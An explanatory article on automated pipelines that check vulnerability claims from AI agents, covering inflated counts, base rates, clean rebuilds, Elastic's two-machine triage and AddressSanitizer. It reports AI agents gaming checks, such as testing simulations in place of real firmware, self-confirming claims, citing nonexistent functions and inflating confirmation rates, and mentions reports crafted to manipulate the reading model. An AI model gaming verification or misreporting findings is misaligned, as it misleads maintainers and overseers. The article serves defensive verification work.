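# Automated reproduction of vulnerabilities reported by AI agents: how the checks work and how they can be gamed

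## Why a count of reported vulnerabilities has to be checked

A software vulnerability is a bug, or mistake in a program, that lets someone do what the program's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files or running code on another person's machine. Most bugs don't give an attacker any such ability. A bug may misplace a button, or it may crash the program, making it stop abruptly. Some crashes are symptoms of a vulnerability, but a great many are only a nuisance. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, a guide for people who report flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, reserves the developers' private security list for bugs that give attackers a capability they should not have on a correctly configured system. Reporters often misjudge which bugs qualify. In *ignore the slop*, Daniel Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability,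 and that human reporters are too. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, and much of what outsiders know about AI-assisted reports comes from that project.

For the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for automated systems that find and fix flaws, the organisers planted vulnerabilities in copies of real programs. Stenberg later described one in curl, in the code that handles a line of text a web server sends along with a page. The altered code copied that text into a 64-byte block of memory without checking that it would fit, so a longer line made curl write past the end of the block. A proof of concept (PoC), which the contest calls a proof of vulnerability, is an input or program that triggers a claimed flaw. Here it could be a server response with 200 characters in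 that line. An exploit turns the flaw to an attacker's use, for instance through excess bytes that make curl run the attacker's own instructions. A patch changes the code to remove the flaw, in this case by checking the length before the copy.

An AI agent is a language model with tools: it reads source code, compiles programs, runs commands and chooses its next step from the results. It works in sessions, each of which starts from a task ("look for vulnerabilities in this library") and ends with a written account of what the agent found. Each entry in that account is a claim that a given piece of software has a given flaw, with whatever evidence the agent supplies. A claim becomes a confirmed finding once something other than the agent has reproduced its stated effect. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, concludes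 that by October 2025 agents could discover, prove and patch real vulnerabilities without human help. In the same review, the share of claims that turned out to be real ranges from about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, so the number of claims alone is a poor guide to the number of real vulnerabilities.

### Four ways for the number to rise

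A count of reported vulnerabilities is an easy way to measure an agent, a researcher or a security team, but it becomes less reliable when rewards or decisions depend on it. Until the end of January 2026, curl paid a bug bounty, a reward for each valid report. When the developers ended it, they wrote that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. An agent can also inflate its count without any intent to deceive. If its developers train it on the number of findings, or its operators keep whichever set-up reports the most, they select for anything that raises the number. There are at least four ways to raise it without finding another flaw.

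The most obvious problem is that a reported vulnerability may not be real. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, ran it over curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the project a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, Stenberg and the curl security team accepted only one, of low severity, so the reported count was five times too high. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already sets out, and one was an ordinary bug. According to the report's note on method, the model had re-verified every candidate by inspecting the source, so the same model had both made the claims and confirmed them. The scan was still useful, because the report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with very few false positives.

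Duplicates are harder to object to, because each report may be true. The Linux kernel's developers found that several researchers using AI discover the same bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. In a May 2026 release message, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote that people spent their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the problem a week or a month before. Agents that use the same model on the same target are likely to repeat each other's reports, and an agent that keeps no memory between sessions is likely to repeat its own. A single flaw can also cause several different crashes, so deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw requires separate methods.

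Other reports describe real behaviour that doesn't matter or that falls outside what the software promises. Linux developers judge that most of the bugs sent to their security list are regular bugs that the reporter has mistaken for security bugs. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes well-written, technically accurate reports of what happens after a user chooses to download and run a malicious repository. GitHub regards that choice as the user's responsibility, so it doesn't count these reports as flaws in its service. *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports, 3,000 of them involving AI, from 101 open-source projects. Among the AI-involved reports that the projects' maintainers judged invalid, 25.38% described expected behaviour and 22.54% were out of scope, with some reports in both groups.

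Invented evidence is the most troublesome of the four for anyone who builds an automatic check, because it imitates what the check looks for. Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* described reports to curl that cited functions that do not exist. A script that only checks whether a report contains a crash log would miss this, though a person who knows the code would notice it quickly. It is hard to tell how much of the bad evidence is invented and how much is honest error. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of the reproducers (test cases meant to trigger the bug) that reporters had openly labelled as AI-generated, against 5.14% of the others, but the first figure represents only eight of 34 reproducers. The researchers attributed many of the rejections of AI-generated material to missing context, which left the model to fill gaps with assumptions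 that failed in testing.

### The arithmetic of rare flaws

Even an honest checker with low error rates produces mostly false alarms when vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a vulnerability could be, and 10 of them have one. A checker flags 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. On average it raises 9.5 true alarms and 49.5 false ones, so about 16% of its alarms are right.

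In general, let *p* be the share of places with a flaw, *s* the share of flaws that the checker catches and *f* the share of sound places that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is then

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, nearly everything hangs on *f*, as a few variations on the example show.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
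| As above | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Checker catches every flaw | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| Checker flags 1% of sound places | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Checker flags 0.1% of sound places | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Developers have fixed 8 of the 10 flaws | 1.9 | 49.9 | 4% |
| A second, independent check with the same error rates | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |

A better flaw-finder barely changes the result. Careful maintenance makes it worse, so the same tool will look less reliable on a well-kept project than on a neglected one. A confirmation rate (the share of an agent's claims that survive checking) therefore means little without knowing which code the claims are about. The last row shows why a pipeline helps, since a second check no better than the first raises the share of correct alarms from 16% to 78% and loses only half a flaw on average. That works only if the second check errs independently of the first. If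 it passes whatever misled the first one, as may happen when a model reviews its own findings, all 49.5 false alarms remain.

### What the reports did to maintainers

During 2025 the curl developers complained mostly of junk. They closed the bounty, moved away from HackerOne, the platform on which they had been taking reports, and returned to it in March 2026 without the rewards. By April Stenberg was describing a different problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, nearly all written with AI, and 15–16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, which matched or beat the level before AI reports became common. (The likeness to the 16% in the worked example is a coincidence. Many of curl's other reports described genuine bugs.)

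Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reported that Stenberg gives most of the credit to better tools rather than to the end of the bounty, because maintainers of many other projects saw the same change and plenty of them do not use HackerOne. The bounty ended in the same months as the tools improved, so curl's record alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

Good reports took more work than bad ones. In May the project was receiving more than one report a day, and each real one requires a patch, a search for the version that introduced the flaw, and a public advisory. Stenberg, who already worked more than 50 hours a week, wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. The heavy load continued after the spring. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced a release for 14 October that would fix twenty-two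 vulnerabilities.

The Linux kernel went through the same two phases. Willy Tarreau, who works on its security list, posted figures on the news site LWN under the user name wtarreau. According to *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), the list received two or three reports a week some two years earlier and about ten a week over the following year, with junk accounting for the increase. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope. The developers' view that most reports to the list are not about security bugs is consistent with this if the reporters have found real bugs and overrated them. In May, Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed rules for AI-assisted reports, which the kernel's guide now contains. Reporters are to write briefly, keep to verifiable facts about impact, and test both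 the reproducer and the proposed fix before sending a report.

Across the 101 projects that Liu and colleagues studied, the AI-involved share of bug reports rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These reports were more complete than others from the same project and quarter, but maintainers did not find them valid significantly more often, so completeness is a poor guide to validity. Among AI-involved reports that received a verdict, the valid share rose by about 4.9 percentage points a quarter, but the share of AI-involved reports with no clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Reports of bugs that an AI had discovered fared worst. Maintainers closed 160 of them within 90 days, 96 without a clear verdict, and 71 of those 96 received no comments.

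So a large volume of reports also makes the true ones harder to find. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared, only 5–26% of reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers led to fixes, against 58–94% of curated reports, though the programmes had such different targets that the way reports were sent can't explain the whole gap. Human researchers are affected too. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, complains that organisations now take far longer to act on real flaws, and doubts that he will keep sending original research to some of them.

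GitHub responded in May 2026 by requiring a working proof of concept that demonstrates real exploitation. It now treats a report as incomplete if it argues that a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing it, and researchers must validate the output of any AI tool before they submit it. In July GitHub also changed its payments, with the stated aim that "you don't earn more by submitting more". Under GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026), a low-severity finding in the public programme earns $250 and a critical one $10,000, and newcomers without a track record get at most four initial submissions. Researchers with proven results can join an invitation-only tier that pays more.

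A PoC requirement is less certain to work than its popularity suggests. Lbath and colleagues grade the evidence for it as weak, because two bounty programmes had adopted it but neither reported a measured effect. Data from Liu and colleagues support it indirectly. Reports had 2.25 times the odds of being judged valid if the reporter had used AI to reproduce the failure, while using AI to write the text made no significant difference. The same researchers then submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs, each with a reproducer that they had re-run on the latest version. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and left the rest undecided. Those bugs all came from fuzzing, which feeds a program generated inputs until something breaks and so tends to yield a reproducer anyway.

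Requiring evidence also leads reporters to submit more of it. Stenberg notes that a reproducer used to be the hard part of a report and now takes a prompt or two. Each reproducer still has to be run and checked against the reporter's claim, and at several reports a day, most of that work has to be automated.

### The steps of a reproduction pipeline

1. The pipeline re-runs each claim on a clean copy of the software, out of the agent's reach, and records what happens.
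2. To confirm a memory error, it builds the software with a sanitizer, checking code that stops the program and prints a report when it detects an error such as access to invalid memory.
3. To confirm an exploit that causes no crash, it looks for an effect that only a working exploit could have, such as the recovery of a canary, a secret random string placed behind the defence in question.
4. It applies each candidate patch, then tests whether the flaw is gone and whether the software still does what it did before.
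5. It groups the claims that share an underlying flaw, counts that flaw once and rates its severity.
6. The pipeline's builders work out which of these checks the agent could influence, and which could fail together for the same reason.
7. Human reviewers examine a sample of claims in full to estimate how often the automated verdicts are wrong.
8. The pipeline compares the agent's account of its session with the record of what it did.

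## Re-running a claim outside the agent's reach

How well a re-run can test a claim depends first on how precisely the agent wrote the claim down.

### What a claim must contain

Suppose an agent reports that curl overflows a block of memory when a server sends a long line. To test this, someone has to choose a version of curl, the options to compile it with and the length of the line. If no overflow occurs, the claim may be false or one of those choices may be wrong. A re-runnable claim therefore specifies all of them. The table gives the details for the flaw that DARPA's organisers planted in curl.

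| Item | What it pins down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The commit (a saved state of the source code with its own identifier) of the program and of each library it uses | The contest's altered copy of curl, by commit |
| Build options | Compiler, compiler settings, optional features, any sanitizer | Default features, with a sanitizer for memory errors |
| Configuration | Settings, user accounts, stored data, other services that must be running | Default settings, no login |
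| Input | The PoC and the exact command that delivers it | A small server that replies with a 200-character line, and the curl command that contacts it |
| Expected effect | The observation that would count as success | A write past the end of the 64-byte block, in the function that copies the line |

The expected effect needs the most care to specify. "It crashes" is too vague, since programs crash for many reasons, including a bad build. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) use a language model to work out, for each flaw, the conditions that must hold before the attack and the state that should follow it, such as a particular memory fault or a jump in processor use. They reported reproducing 71 of 102 published flaws this way.

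That result held up poorly when someone else re-ran it. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, executed all 102 cases and found that 58 of the scripts named a different flaw than their folder did. Chen then repeated 30 tests that had produced a sign of success, this time on software with the official fix, and the sign still appeared in 20. Harmless input also produced the sign in 7 of 19 cases. One script was supposed to show that a malformed message triggers a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Instead, it called one of the library's functions with an empty value, which crashes fixed and unfixed versions alike. Only two cases had passed every comparison, although Chen had not yet run all the comparisons on every case.

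A good claim also includes a control, an input that is as similar to the PoC as possible but should not produce the effect. For curl, this could be the same server with a 20-character line. A newly found flaw has no official fix to compare against, so the control is the best comparison available at this stage.

### The clean rebuild

With such a claim in hand, the procedure is short.

1. The pipeline copies the claim and its input files out of the agent's workspace and stores a hash of them, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change.
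2. It downloads the source code from the project's own repository, at the stated version, and builds it with its own scripts. Nothing that the agent compiled, edited or installed comes along.
3. It starts a disposable machine from a saved image, with limits on time, memory and network access, and delivers the input.
4. A program outside that machine records the output, the exit status and any crash report, and stores them where the agent cannot write.
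5. The pipeline runs the control input in the same way and then destroys the machine.

Fixed rules then compare the record with the expected effect. For example, *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, bases its verdicts on recorded events and predefined rules, never on a model's opinion of what happened. It also separates events that the add-on caused from those produced by the test environment's start-up.

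Re-running a claim outside the agent's set-up discards what is often most of a session's work, but it avoids relying on a set-up in which the agent may have taken shortcuts. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the catalogue number of a known flaw in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers, and told them to reproduce it. In 45.3% of 450 runs, the agent tested a simulation instead of the real firmware. A PoC that works against a simulation written to be vulnerable to it is no evidence about the real product, so *ReproBench* gave such runs no credit for starting the service or triggering the flaw.

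*Antiproof* (2026) includes similar rules in its instructions to the agent that prepares the test environments. Each environment must run the real project or a faithful package of it, keep the vulnerable version, and match the build options in the report. Trial runs during set-up may use only harmless input, so that nothing resembling the attack reaches the environment before the test.

Input files that contain only data, such as an image or a network message, are easy to move into the checking environment. But many PoCs are programs, which can print whatever their writers like. One script in Chen's audit always printed its success message, without checking for the effect. The safest arrangement is to run the PoC in its own container (an isolated set of processes on a shared machine), let it reach the target only as an outside attacker would, and watch the target. The PoC's printed output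 can help with debugging but shouldn't count towards the verdict.

*AnyPoC* (2026) has a separate agent re-run each PoC in a fresh environment without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. This keeps the first agent's argument from influencing the verdict, although the verdict still depends on a language model. For a report about a 64-bit number cut down to 32 bits, the checking agent tried the PoC in several settings and saw none of the expected signals.

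Build scripts already exist for many open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, maintains containerised builds for over 1,000 projects. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these builds as the common format for running several of the AI Cyber Challenge systems on new targets. It also saves a snapshot of each compiled project so that later tests can start without another full build. A pipeline that is expected to run the same target hundreds of times should save snapshots too.

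### Why the environment is often the hard part

Old software is difficult to build. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) set out to rebuild C and C++ programs in which OSS-Fuzz had recorded thousands of flaws, and to trigger each flaw again. A program's source code usually survives, but the libraries it depends on change. The image-processing program ImageMagick relies on 15 components, and an old version of it will probably not compile with new versions of the others. Build scripts also download files from addresses that no longer work, often in the middle of compilation, when it is awkward to intervene.

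ARVO restores every component to its version at the time, supplies a matching base system and redirects dead links. Mei and colleagues tried both ARVO and OSS-Fuzz's own reproduction tool, which resets only the main program, on 100 randomly chosen OSS-Fuzz issues. An earlier dataset, OSS-Fuzz-OSV, inherits that tool's limits.

| Components in the project | Issues | Reproduced by OSS-Fuzz's tool | Reproduced by ARVO |
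|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2–4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5–10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| More than 10 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 81 |

All 100 issues came with an input that had once crashed the program, so the older tool's 37% reproduction rate is little indication of whether the flaws were real. The older tool failed on every project with five or more components. ARVO reproduced 81 of the issues, but only 46 when Mei and colleagues switched off its control of component versions, and 34 when they switched off all three of its techniques. They found only 53 distinct missing resources in eight years of records, and expect such repairs to take a few hours a year.

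ARVO's full dataset holds 6,138 reproduced flaws from 311 projects. ARVO does not require the new crash to have the same type and address as the original, so some of these may be different bugs that the same input triggers. A pipeline that must confirm a particular claim needs a stricter match.

Mei and colleagues also found that many of the failures came from errors in the OSS-Fuzz records rather than from ARVO. If a rebuilt program didn't behave as recorded, they could run the original program, which OSS-Fuzz had archived, on the same input. If that didn't crash either, the record was wrong. About 1,500 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%) contained wrong information about the crash or the fix. Some crashes had never been consistent. In other records, OSS-Fuzz had identified the wrong change as the fix. One of these changes was an edit to a README file, and the real fix came nearly two years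 later. More than 300 flaws marked as fixed still crashed the latest version. These errors came from a careful, automated process in which nobody had a motive to exaggerate, so they are a reason not to treat any database of past findings as the truth.

An agent's claim usually concerns current software, where dead links matter less. A pipeline should still archive the complete environment on the day of the first run, since someone may want to repeat the test a year later.

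Web applications add another difficulty because they need databases, user accounts and several services running together. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested three agents, each with three models, on 80 published web flaws. They scored each stage separately, giving the agent correct results for the earlier stages. Depending on the agent and model, the agents set up a working environment for 20–39% of the flaws. They wrote exploit code that ran without errors in 25–70% of cases, but it triggered the flaw in only 9–21%. When the agents had to complete every stage themselves, the best combination of agent and model succeeded on 22.5% of the flaws within three tries.

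When code ran but did not trigger the flaw, the cause was often missing configuration. On 12 flaws that let an attacker insert database commands, the best combination succeeded in 67% of cases when the researchers supplied a login token, 50% when it had to log in itself, and 8% when it had no login information. A true claim can therefore look false because a password was left out. The models tested, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and the absolute rates are certainly out of date.

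The bottleneck remains with newer models, at least for difficult targets. He and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 30 firmware flaws. Agents got the real firmware's service running properly in only 11 of 150 combinations of flaw and model, and in eight of those they went on to trigger the flaw.

### CVE-Genie

*CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of automatic reproduction from public descriptions. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, typically with a short description, a list of affected versions and some links. The team ran their system on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025. It reproduced 428 of them (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. In an earlier project, experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities by hand, nearly ten hours each.

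CVE-Genie starts each attempt on a fresh copy of a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. One group of agents reads the CVE and sets up the vulnerable version, and another writes an exploit. A third writes a verifier, a script that runs the exploit and prints a secret string only if the effect described in the CVE occurs. At each stage a critic, a separate model call, reviews the work and can send it back.

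On 15 flaws that the full system reproduced reliably, removing the critics cut the successes to eight, and a single agent doing the whole job reproduced none. In one run, the flaw was that deeply nested input caused a "RecursionError" in sqlparse, a library for database queries. The first verifier accepted any output that contained that word, so an exploit could have passed by printing it. After the critic objected, the new verifier also checked the library's version and required the error to come from the library's own file.

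Most failures again happened during set-up. While choosing models, the team tracked 60 flaws through the stages. The best model set up the right software for 32, the system then produced valid exploits for 16 of those, and it wrote sound verifiers for 15 of the 16. Of the 45 flaws that failed, 28 did so before the system had tried an exploit. When set-up failed, models tended to build a mock-up of the project, and even five rounds of feedback from the critic didn't fix this. Models also installed the newest version of a package when the task called for the vulnerable one.

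The system's final verdicts were mostly wrong in rejecting exploits that worked, not in accepting ones that failed. The researchers examined 50 of the successes by hand and found all 50 correct. They also examined 50 of the failures and found 12 in which the exploit had worked but the system had rejected it because the logs contained too little proof. If that rate holds for all 413 failures, the system wrongly rejected about 100 good reproductions. This is a sensible trade-off when building a dataset, since a wrong entry does more harm than a missing one. Wrong rejections matter more when a pipeline is used to check an agent's claims, because each one may leave a real flaw unfixed.

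CVE-Genie's own agents build the software, write the exploit and write the verifier, all on the same virtual machine, so it also isn't an independent check of the kind described above. It starts from flaws that others have already established, and it often has the official fix to look at. Given only the short description, it reproduced 9 of the 15 reliable cases.

When a whole project will not build, *FORGE* (2026) generates a small application that imports the real vulnerable package at the right version. This can confirm a flaw in the package, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the flaw through the application where the agent claimed to have found it. The record should therefore describe the result as narrower than the agent's claim.

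### Elastic's two machines

The search software company Elastic has to test the claims strangers submit to its bug bounty, which received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. *Agents vs. agents* (Kakavas, 2026) describes the system that now sorts these reports for about $2 each. The system divides the work between two virtual machines, which both shut down after 30 minutes.

The model Claude runs on the analysis machine, where it reads the report, judges whether the problem is real and whether an attacker could plausibly exploit it, and recommends what to do next. A separate review then scores the report independently before comparing its result with the first assessment. The analysis machine runs no code from the report. If the recommendation is to reproduce the problem, a reproduction machine installs the relevant Elastic products and carries out the reporter's steps in a container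 with one processor core, 512 MB of memory, a five-minute limit and no internet access. The test script can read its workspace but not change it. A human engineer makes the final decision on every report.

Elastic separates the two machines because a vulnerability report may contain malicious code or text meant to manipulate the model that reads it. The reproduction machine has no access to the archive of past reports, and the key for posting on HackerOne stays outside both machines. Elastic uses virtual machines because containers on one host share its kernel, which makes them weaker protection against a breakout. The same layout suits claims from a company's own agents, which may have read hostile text during their sessions.

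Elastic reports that the system's recommendation matched the engineer's decision 85% of the time on 764 past reports with known outcomes. This figure measures how well the system reproduces past decisions, including any mistakes in them. Kakavas notes that people and models both tend to adopt the reporter's framing. If the engineer and the system are both misled this way on the same report, their shared mistake counts as agreement.

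The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 764 reports the engineers had rejected. If they had rejected 80%, a system that rejected everything would agree with them 80% of the time. Elastic's results on a sample of 300 reports, which it used to tune the rules, are more informative. After five rounds of tuning, the system agreed with the engineers on 84% of the sample, but engineers had accepted only 68% of the reports that the system would have accepted. Elastic also calibrated the rules against its whole archive of more than 3,300 reports, which probably included the 764. The system has been handling live reports since the summer, but Elastic had not published its accuracy on those when the article appeared in August.

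The 85% isn't a rate of successful reproduction, because the system rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage without running anything. Rejecting a report this way is reasonable when it describes intended behaviour, since no run could settle that question, but the decision relies on a model's judgement. Elastic says about half of the reports that reach the reproduction machine are confirmed. Many of the rest fail because the reporter tested an old version without the fix, or because the behaviour is normal under the reporter's settings. Claude also interprets the output of each reproduction, which accounts for most of the reproduction's cost of $0.80 to $4.90. Where the expected effect is clear, fixed rules would be cheaper, and persuasive text in the output couldn't change their result.

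### Flaws that trigger only sometimes

Some real flaws don't appear on every run. The usual cause is a race condition, in which two parts of a program work at the same time and the fault occurs only if one of them gets ahead at the wrong moment. Mei and colleagues' method reproduced 78 of 100 randomly chosen bug reports for the Linux kernel. Of the rest, two failed to build and 20 ran but did not crash before the time limit, typically because of race conditions.

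If a flaw triggers with probability *p* on each run, a single run misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per run | Seen within 10 runs | Runs needed for 95% | Runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 97% | 9 | 13 |
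| 10% | 65% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 | 459 |

Ten runs are thus usually enough to catch a flaw that triggers 30% of the time, but they miss about a third of the flaws that trigger 10% of the time. A claim about an intermittent flaw should include the agent's own count ("4 crashes in 20 runs") so that the pipeline can choose *n* in advance. Extra runs take little time once the software is built, especially if they start from a snapshot.

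The formula assumes that *p* is the same on the pipeline's machine as on the agent's, but it often won't be. A race between two threads may never occur on a machine with one processor core, however many times the pipeline repeats the run, so it makes sense to vary the number of cores and the load between batches.

Repetition also raises the number of false alarms. If a test wrongly passes on 1% of runs, perhaps because the machine was busy and a time limit ran out, the chance of at least one false pass in ten runs is nearly 10%. CVE-Genie had to rely on limits such as a three-second cutoff for some flaws that slow a program down or exhaust its memory, and Ullah and colleagues warn that an exploit could pass on one machine and fail on another. The remedy is to run the control input as many times as the PoC, on the same machine, and compare how often each one passes.

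### "Not reproduced" and "false"

When nothing happens in a run, the claim may be false, but there are many other possible explanations. The build may have used the wrong version of a library, the login may have failed, the run may have timed out, or the flaw may be intermittent. The test may also have missed a success. In one of Chen's cases, the Log4j flaw, the attack code ran as intended, but the script recorded a failure because it checked for a marker file that nothing created.

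A pipeline needs evidence against a claim to call it false. For example, the function that the agent describes might not exist in the stated version, or a recording of the run might show the input reaching the suspect line of code, where a length check that the agent said was missing rejected it. A run that merely shows no sign of the bug isn't enough. *From Instructions to Exploits* reserves the verdict "inconclusive" for runs that never reached the suspicious code, ran out of time, had incomplete monitoring or otherwise produced too little evidence.

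| Verdict | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The expected effect, its absence with the control input, and the number of runs of each |
| Not reproduced | Proof that the right version ran and received the input, the number of runs, and the conditions |
| Not tested | The step that failed, such as the build, the login or the time limit |
| Refuted | The specific statement in the claim that is wrong, and the evidence against it |

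The pipeline should record the number of runs behind a "not reproduced" result, so that a later reader can decide whether another hundred are worth the money. Ten runs without the effect are good evidence against a flaw that triggers more than about 26% of the time under those conditions, because such a flaw would have appeared at least once with at least 95% probability. They are much weaker evidence against a rarer flaw. The pipeline should also keep the environment, because the claim may reproduce once the agent supplies a missing setting.

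The categories also change the confirmation rate. Of CVE-Genie's 413 failures, 198 used up their time or money budget in all three attempts. The success rate is 51% over all 841 CVEs, or 67% if those 198 are left out as not tested. Both figures are legitimate if the report labels them, and Chen's protocol also gives best-case and worst-case bounds for whatever remains unknown. But if only the higher figure affects an agent's score, the agent can raise it by attaching its weakest claims to software that nobody can build.

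## Confirming memory errors with sanitizers

A machine can directly observe the expected effect of one large class of flaws, memory errors. C and C++ programs manage their own memory, and a bug can make them read or write outside the blocks they have reserved. Often nothing visible happens. A write two bytes past the end of a block may land in unused padding and let the program exit normally, or it may damage data and cause a crash much later in an unrelated function. A sanitizer catches the bad access itself, whether or not the program would have crashed.

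### How AddressSanitizer works

The most widely used sanitizer is AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues at Google presented in a 2012 paper of the same name. It has the compiler insert a short check before each memory access in a program. A library that runs with the program keeps a record, called shadow memory, of which bytes the program may use.

One shadow byte covers eight bytes of the program's own memory. Blocks on the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs, normally start at a multiple of eight. Within any group of eight bytes, therefore, only the first *k* can be usable, with *k* between 0 and 8. A shadow value of 0 means that all eight are usable, a value from 1 to 7 means that only that many are, and a negative value means that none are. To find the right shadow byte, the check computes

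shadow address = (address >> 3) + offset,

where ">> 3" divides by eight and drops the remainder, and the offset is a constant for each platform. An access to eight bytes is an error unless the shadow value is 0. For an access to one, two or four bytes, it is an error if the shadow value *k* is not 0 and

(address mod 8) + size of access > *k*.

A negative *k* always meets this condition.

AddressSanitizer can catch a stray access only if it hits memory that the shadow marks as unusable. It therefore replaces the standard functions for reserving and freeing memory. Its versions leave a gap, called a redzone, on either side of each block and mark it unusable, or "poison" it. The compiler puts similar redzones around global variables and around the local variables that functions keep on the stack. When the program frees a block, AddressSanitizer poisons the whole block and holds it in a queue,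 256 MB long by default in 2012, before the memory can be reused. If the program uses an old pointer to that block in the meantime, the access hits poisoned memory. This error, a use-after-free, accounted for 210 of the roughly 300 bugs that AddressSanitizer found in the Chromium browser in its first ten months.

AddressSanitizer has low enough overhead to use in every re-run. In the 2012 benchmarks, it made programs 73% slower on average and increased their memory use 3.4 times.

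### From an input to a report

Suppose a program reserves a 10-byte block on the heap and copies the letters of a user's name into it, one at a time, without checking the length. The block starts at address 8,000 (real addresses are much larger). The first shadow byte for the block is 0, the second is 2 because only the first two of the next eight bytes belong to the block, and the third is negative because the eight bytes it covers are all in the redzone. The user enters "Bartholomew", which has 11 letters.

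| Letter | Address | Shadow value | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (B) | 8,000 | 0 | All eight bytes usable | Write goes ahead |
| 8th (o) | 8,007 | 0 | All eight bytes usable | Write goes ahead |
| 9th (m) | 8,008 | 2 | 0 + 1 is not more than 2 | Write goes ahead |
| 10th (e) | 8,009 | 2 | 1 + 1 is not more than 2 | Write goes ahead |
| 11th (w) | 8,010 | 2 | 2 + 1 is more than 2 | Error |

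AddressSanitizer stops the program before it writes the "w" and prints a report. The ten-letter name "Maximilian" would produce no report, so it makes a good control input.

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) includes a real report of the same kind. Theori is a security company that competed in the AI Cyber Challenge. Its system overflowed a block of memory in the database engine SQLite with about 64,000 letters "A". The table compares the main parts of that report with those that the name example would produce.

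| Part of the report | Name example | SQLite |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Heap buffer overflow | Heap buffer overflow |
| Access | Write of 1 byte | Write of 1 byte |
| Call stack (the functions running at that moment, innermost first) | The copying function, then its callers | `zipfilePutU16`, then its callers |
| Position | 0 bytes after a 10-byte block | 0 bytes after a 65,656-byte block |
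| Origin of the block | The function that reserved it | `zipfileConnect`, through SQLite's memory functions |
| Shadow bytes, with the failed one in brackets | 00 [02] fa fa | 00 00 [fa] fa |

("fa" is the negative value that marks a heap redzone.) A claim can list most of these items as its expected effect. If an agent claims a one-byte write past the end of SQLite's zip buffer, fixed rules can check the claimed error type, access and function against the report.

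A run without a report is weaker evidence, because AddressSanitizer misses some errors. An access that jumps far past the end of a block can skip the redzone and land in another valid block. A use-after-free can go undetected if the program has since allocated and freed enough memory to push the old block out of the queue. Libraries compiled without the sanitizer don't get the checks.

The sanitizer may also be missing from the whole program. Li, Che and colleagues (2026) found in *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation* that an agent may add the right compiler option but a later option in the build script may cancel it. The program still compiles, but it never produces a sanitizer report. Their system searches the compiled program for text that the sanitizer adds, such as "__sanitizer". A pipeline should do the same before it records "not reproduced".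 It can also build and run a small program with a known overflow, using the same build settings, to check that the sanitizer reports it.

### Other sanitizers

AddressSanitizer doesn't detect reads of uninitialised memory. MemorySanitizer does, which matters because leftover data can include passwords or keys. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counted the crash types in 1,507 past flaws from OSS-Fuzz. Reads past the end of a heap block made up 30.4% and uses of uninitialised memory 19.0%, so a pipeline with AddressSanitizer alone would miss nearly a fifth of such a collection. The two sanitizers need separate builds. The program's libraries also need to be compiled with MemorySanitizer, which can otherwise raise false alarms about data that a library has filled in.

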